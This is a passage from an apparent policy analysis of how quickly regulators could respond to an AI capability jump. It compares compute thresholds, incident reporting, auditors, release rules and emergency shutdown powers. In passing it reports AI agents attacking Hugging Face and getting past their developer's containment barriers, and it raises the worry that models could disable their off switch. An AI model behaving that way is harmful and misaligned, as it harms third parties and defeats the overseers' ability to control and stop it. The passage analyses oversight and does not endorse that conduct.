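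The way these cases became public may also make restraint look more common than it is. Companies announced most of the pauses themselves, while most of the accelerations became known because employees talked to journalists. For most of the pauses, no outsider has confirmed when the work stopped or what continued. Developers have more reason to publicize a pause than a shortened test, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often developers hold back. The cases also leave out times when a developer considered a pause and decided against it.

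## Can regulators respond in time?

No developer is known to have voluntarily delayed a major training run by much more than seven weeks in 2026. If a jump required a six-month stop, a government would probably have to order it. Officials would have to learn of the jump, judge how dangerous it was, and have the legal power to act. Then they would have to make the developer comply, and the developer's models could keep improving throughout this process.

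The table gives rough figures for each step. The middle column applies if lawmakers start work only once officials understand the danger. The last column applies if lawmakers have already passed the emergency powers that California's government proposed in November 2026.

| Step | No powers in place | Powers in place |
|---|---|---|
| Learn of the jump | Up to 3 months | 2 days |
| Judge it | 3 months | 2 weeks |
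| Gain legal power | 5 to 6 months | None |
| Enforce | A few days | A few days |
| Total | 11 to 12 months | About 3 weeks |

California law makes the largest developers summarise the risks of their internal models every three months, so a jump could go unreported for that long. METR's review of Anthropic took about three months. Evaluators already working inside a company might manage in two weeks, though that is a guess. Governor Gavin Newsom said a new state administration would need an extra five to six months to pass AI rules, according to KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026).

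If time horizons double every four months, models could handle tasks about seven or eight times as long by the end of the slower process, compared with about 13 percent longer after three weeks. Most of the difference comes from work that lawmakers and evaluators can do before a jump happens.

### The rules in force

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. In the United States, California acted first with Senate Bill 53, which Governor Newsom signed in 2025. SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). New York's RAISE Act and a law in Illinois are similar. The table compares the European, Californian and New York laws with California's November proposals,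 which are not yet law.

| Rule | Trigger | Reporting deadline | Unreleased models | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ training calculations, or a decision by the Commission | Two weeks to declare a model over the threshold; serious incidents "without undue delay" | Mostly only those intended for the EU market | Can restrict or recall a model on the market; no express power over training |
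| California, SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ training calculations; most duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million | 15 days for critical incidents, 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Regular summaries of the risks from internal use | None |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much as in California | 72 hours for safety incidents | Much as in California | None |
| California's November proposals | Large developers | 48 hours for critical incidents | Independent checks throughout training | Emergency shutdown, and a cap on automated AI research |

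The EU has the strongest powers of the three existing regimes. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. But the Act would mostly not apply to a developer that kept a new model for its own research and never planned to sell it in Europe. The American laws cover some internal use, though they only require the developer to describe the risk.

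The deadlines are also less useful for detecting a jump than they look, because most of them start with an incident, and a model can become far more capable without hurting anybody. CalMatters notes that SB 53 sets a high bar, covering incidents that involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving 50 or more deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or over $1 billion in theft or damage. Campaigners want a lower bar that would cover incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. With a 48-hour deadline, officials would learn of such an attack sooner, but still only after a model had carried it out.

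### Why compute thresholds can miss a jump

Lawmakers chose training compute as a trigger because it is fairly easy to count and previously predicted a model's ability well. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that this trigger works badly once developers find other ways to improve their models. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked, had the same weakness because it relied on a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations.

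A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six calculations per parameter for each token of training text. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ calculations,

which is just below the EU's threshold. The developer then lets the model reason for 100,000 tokens before it answers, instead of 1,000. Each answer now takes about 100 times as much computing, and the model may solve problems it used to fail. Its training total is still 9 × 10²⁴, because the extra work happens when somebody uses it.

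Further training causes a similar problem even where the law counts it, as SB 53 does. If reinforcement learning adds 5 percent to the model's 9 × 10²⁴ training calculations, the total is 9.45 × 10²⁴, still below the threshold, though the model may have become far more capable. A better training method could also make the model far more capable without adding any calculations.

TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* describes a June 2025 report in which experts appointed by Governor Newsom pointed to models that benefit from more time to process information. SB 53, which became law three months later, still used a training-compute threshold.

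Caputo wrote when many people thought pretraining had stopped producing large gains. OpenAI's loss figures since February 2026 suggest it hadn't. His narrower point has held up better, because faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's recent acceleration.

For the leading developers, the more serious problem is that the threshold triggers only once. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count of more than 30 models above 10²⁵ calculations by mid-2025, from 12 developers. The threshold still shows which companies to watch. But when one of them makes a jump in capability, its models have usually been above the threshold for years, so the jump has no new legal effect.

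The European Commission can get around this by deciding that a model below the threshold poses a systemic risk. Caputo expects it to rely on the threshold anyway, because its staff is too small to examine every model. He recommends more transparency and closer attention to other inputs, such as data, the computing power used to run a model, and better algorithms. One of California's proposals fits this advice. It would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

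### Who judges the evidence

A report of a jump in AI capability is of little use to an agency that can't tell whether the jump is dangerous. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws meant to supply people who can make that judgment. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) explains that SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity.

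The November proposals would make this oversight compulsory and continuous. The state would set baseline standards, and licensed organisations would turn them into tests and apply those tests from training through to use. The organisations would also give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. A regulator with the power to act would then see the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's public review.

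Auditors may be captured, meaning that they come to serve the companies they are supposed to check. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. The state could revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence. The proposals also ask the state to consider assigning auditors to companies, so that no company can choose a lenient one. I think assignment matters more, because a regulator may not notice soft pressure until long after an auditor has given in to it.

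*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The caucus plans to respond rapidly after incidents, drawing on members' contacts in industry and intelligence. This may help Congress understand an incident, but the caucus has no right to inspect a model.

### How long it takes to gain the power to act

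California shows how slow the third step can be even when the politicians in charge mostly agree. In 2024 the legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required outside safety audits and a way to shut models down in an emergency. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and a year later signed SB 53, a compromise based on transparency. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and in September he responded by ordering state agencies to reconsider some of the ideas he had vetoed. The agencies published their recommendations in November.

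Newsom wanted lawmakers to pass the proposals within 30 days, before his term ends, but the legislative calendar makes that unlikely. Chris Micheli, an expert on the California legislature, explains in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session* (2026) that all pending bills died when the old session ended on 30 November. The new legislature meets for about two hours on 7 December and does not meet again until 4 January, the day Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. If Newsom's estimate of another five or six months is right, the law would arrive in about June 2027, eleven months after the attack.

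California has ways to shorten this delay. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that Newsom will issue an order in the second week of December so that agencies can start preparing before the laws pass. Becerra has promised to move quickly. A California bill can also take effect as soon as the governor signs it if two thirds of each house agrees, and Democrats hold more than two thirds of the seats in both. Lawmakers have already drafted several bills, including one by Senator Josh Becker on the pace of AI development.

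Congress has a harder task. President Trump opposes binding rules, and the federal government has so far relied mainly on voluntary promises. In September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that ending a filibuster, a tactic for blocking a vote, takes 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats at 56 senators and at least 259 representatives in the new Congress. Even if all of them voted for a bill, overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

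The leading federal bill is the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July 2026 version, which would require audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that vary with a developer's size. It would also replace differing state laws with uniform national standards. In November, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, published a revision.

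- It would override only the state laws that are weaker, so California could go further.
- It would widen the reporting of safety incidents.
- It would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement.

Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to these changes when Lau and colleagues wrote. The changes would make the bill more useful after a jump but, without his support, perhaps harder to pass. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as protection for whistleblowers, compulsory incident reports to Congress and possibly kill switches, could win enough Republican votes to override a veto. Congress could also attach some of them to bills it has to pass anyway.

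Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, conclude that states are the best hope for fast action. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, agrees and argues that companies could not move all their researchers out of California within a few months to escape the rules. He thinks any limit on self-improvement has to be in place within three to six months, or nine at most. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, gives six to twelve months. Both rely on forecasts that could easily be wrong by a year or more. But if the forecasts are right, a California law passed in June would come near the end of Wiblin's window, and state agencies would still have to put it into practice.

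The executive branch can move much faster. The Commerce Department used export controls to force Claude Fable 5 offline three days after its release. The department needed no new law because Congress had already created this power for other purposes.

### A standard or a waiting period

A government that can regulate releases still has to choose a rule. Qi compares several in a mathematical model that has not yet been peer reviewed. In it, two firms each develop an AI system whose quality rises quickly at first and then more slowly. The firm that releases first gets a share *α* of the market, which is more than half. Each wants to release just before the other, so both release too early.

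In Qi's main example, quality at time *t* is

*q*(*t*) = 1 − e⁻ᵗ

so it starts at zero and approaches 1. The first firm gets 70 percent of the market. The harm to society from a release is (1 − *q*)², and firms ignore it. Money loses about 10 percent of its value per unit of time. A firm with no rival would wait until time 2.40. With a rival, both release at 0.38, when quality is only 32 percent. The best date for society is 2.64.

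Under a minimum quality standard, the regulator forbids any release until quality reaches a set level. If the level is 93 percent, which the firms reach at time 2.64, neither firm can gain by hurrying and both release on the best date. A lower standard still helps a little, but a higher one keeps a good product from the public for too long.

A waiting period does worse in Qi's model. A firm must wait a fixed time between announcing that its AI system is finished and releasing it. Qi assumes that development freezes at the announcement, as it does for a drug under official review. The firms still want to reach the market at 0.38, so with a wait of 0.19 they announce at 0.19. The public gets the system no later than before, but its quality is lower, at only 17 percent.

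This result depends on the freeze. If firms can announce early without penalty and keep improving the model during the wait, they can release it at 0.38 as they would have anyway, and a short wait has no effect. Qi's claim that, without the freeze, firms would release the model later and in better condition therefore doesn't quite follow. A short wait would help only if it started at an event that a firm can't bring forward at will, such as the end of the main training run.

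The next table adds these two cases, calculated with Qi's formulas. Welfare is the value to consumers minus the harm. In the "true finish" row, the wait is assumed to start at 0.38.

| Rule | Release time | Quality | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 32% | −0.59 |
| Wait of 0.19, model frozen | 0.38 | 17% | −1.14 |
| Wait of 0.19, no freeze, early announcement | 0.38 | 32% | −0.59 |
| Wait of 0.19, no freeze, clock starts at true finish | 0.58 | 44% | −0.18 |
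| Best minimum standard | 2.64 | 93% | 0.71 |

So a waiting period can do harm, do nothing or do some good, depending on two details of the rule. The speed limit Amodei proposes for federal law looks more like the fourth row than the second, because developers could keep working on a model's safety during the wait. China's system is closer to the second row, since Qi describes companies submitting a model for official review and then leaving it unchanged. But the freeze applies only to the submitted version, so the company can keep developing the next one. A regulator could also reduce the harm by allowing safety fixes without a fresh review.

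Qi also leaves out that a wait gives officials time to judge the model, which matters a great deal after a jump. In the first table of this section, learning and judging take about 16 days even in the faster case, so a developer that released its model immediately would do so before the regulator had judged it. Qi concedes that a delay could be worthwhile if it helps a regulator separate good models from bad ones.

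The model also assumes that better quality always means less harm, which weakens the case for the standard. That assumption makes sense for a chatbot that gives unreliable medical advice, but a capability jump can make a system both more useful and more dangerous. A rule requiring higher quality could then require a more dangerous product. The standard would have to measure safety separately from ability, for example by how often safeguards stop an attack. Qi also notes that the EU has struggled to write precise technical standards, and that a vague standard may work as a delay in practice.

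Qi also finds that a tax equal to the harm from each release moves the release date only to 0.78, because the firms still race for the larger share. If both firms promise to wait until 2.40, welfare is 0.702, almost as good as the 0.705 under the best standard. But each firm has to believe the other's promise, which is difficult for rivals. The model also covers only releases, so it doesn't apply to a dangerous system that a developer uses only for its own research.

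### Emergency shutdowns

California's November proposals are aimed at that gap as well as at public models. Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, gives the basic condition for an emergency order. An AI system must pose an imminent danger that its developer cannot or will not contain. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control, as UA.News explains. The procedure would then run as follows:

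1. The state orders the developer to halt the model, using the least restrictive measure that removes the threat.
2. The order takes effect at once. The developer can challenge it in court and ask a judge to suspend it in the meantime.
3. The state lifts the order when the imminent danger has passed.
4. The Office of Emergency Services investigates and updates its safety guidance.

Developers would also have to show beforehand that they can shut their models down. Wiblin adds that the models must not be able to disable the off switch. Checking this in advance is sensible, because OpenAI's agents have already got past barriers that OpenAI thought would hold.

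The main argument for having such a power ready is speed. Without it, the state would have to sue, ask the company to cooperate or wait for a new law. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November, four months after it happened. A lawsuit can punish a company and may make others more careful, but it could not have stopped agents that finished their attack in three days.

A separate proposal would let the state cap automated AI research, for example by limiting the computing power a company may use for it. The state could use this authority only once such research created a material risk of catastrophe. The state's report says, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." AI Special Session's *Newsom: call a special session on AI safety* calls for the cap to start now, on the grounds that the danger may become clear only when it is too late.

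A standby power to cap the computing used for automated research could take months to use if officials start preparing only after they declare a danger. To enforce a cap, they must know how much computing power each company has, decide what counts as automated research, and find a way to check compliance. But an immediate cap could easily be set at the wrong level, since nobody outside the companies has good figures yet. The proposed disclosure rule would supply them. A state that collected the figures and wrote the method of enforcement in advance could impose a cap much faster later.

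### Error, abuse and reach

Officials will sometimes order a shutdown that turns out to be unnecessary. If a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as that mistake, a shutdown that would certainly prevent the catastrophe is worthwhile whenever the probability of catastrophe is above about 0.1 percent. Requiring "compelling evidence" of an imminent threat means waiting for a much higher probability, so by this calculation the state would act too late.

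A strict test is meant to prevent abuse, because an official who can shut down a company's main product on slight evidence can also do it, or threaten to, for political reasons. This is a realistic worry. According to the law-firm blog Alston Privacy, a federal court blocked the supply chain risk label that the Pentagon gave Anthropic during their dispute over military uses of Claude. Anthropic also complained that the directive against Fable 5 gave no details of the danger. Newsom is likely to run for president, and one of his successors may dislike a particular AI company as much as some federal officials did.

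California's plan includes some protection against both problems. The state would need evidence, a judge could overrule it, and investigators would examine every order afterwards. But judicial review could make the power too slow or too weak if courts routinely suspended orders while hearing cases. Wiblin considers a court challenge a bigger threat to California's rules than action by Congress.

One compromise would be to require stronger evidence for longer orders. An official with a credible warning could stop a model for three days, but would need much stronger evidence and a judge's approval to keep it off for longer. A wrongful three-day order would still harm a company, but far less than the 18 days that Fable 5 spent offline. An official could still abuse this power by issuing a series of short orders, so the law would have to prevent repeated orders based on the same evidence.

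No version of this power covers every dangerous system. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but not the copies that other people have downloaded. California also can't order a Chinese laboratory to stop, and it may struggle to enforce an order against an American company that trains and runs its models in another state. The power works best on a leading Californian company that has just made a jump and holds the only copy of the new model. Officials also know least in that situation, unless evaluators are already inside the company or the law makes it report new capabilities as well as incidents.
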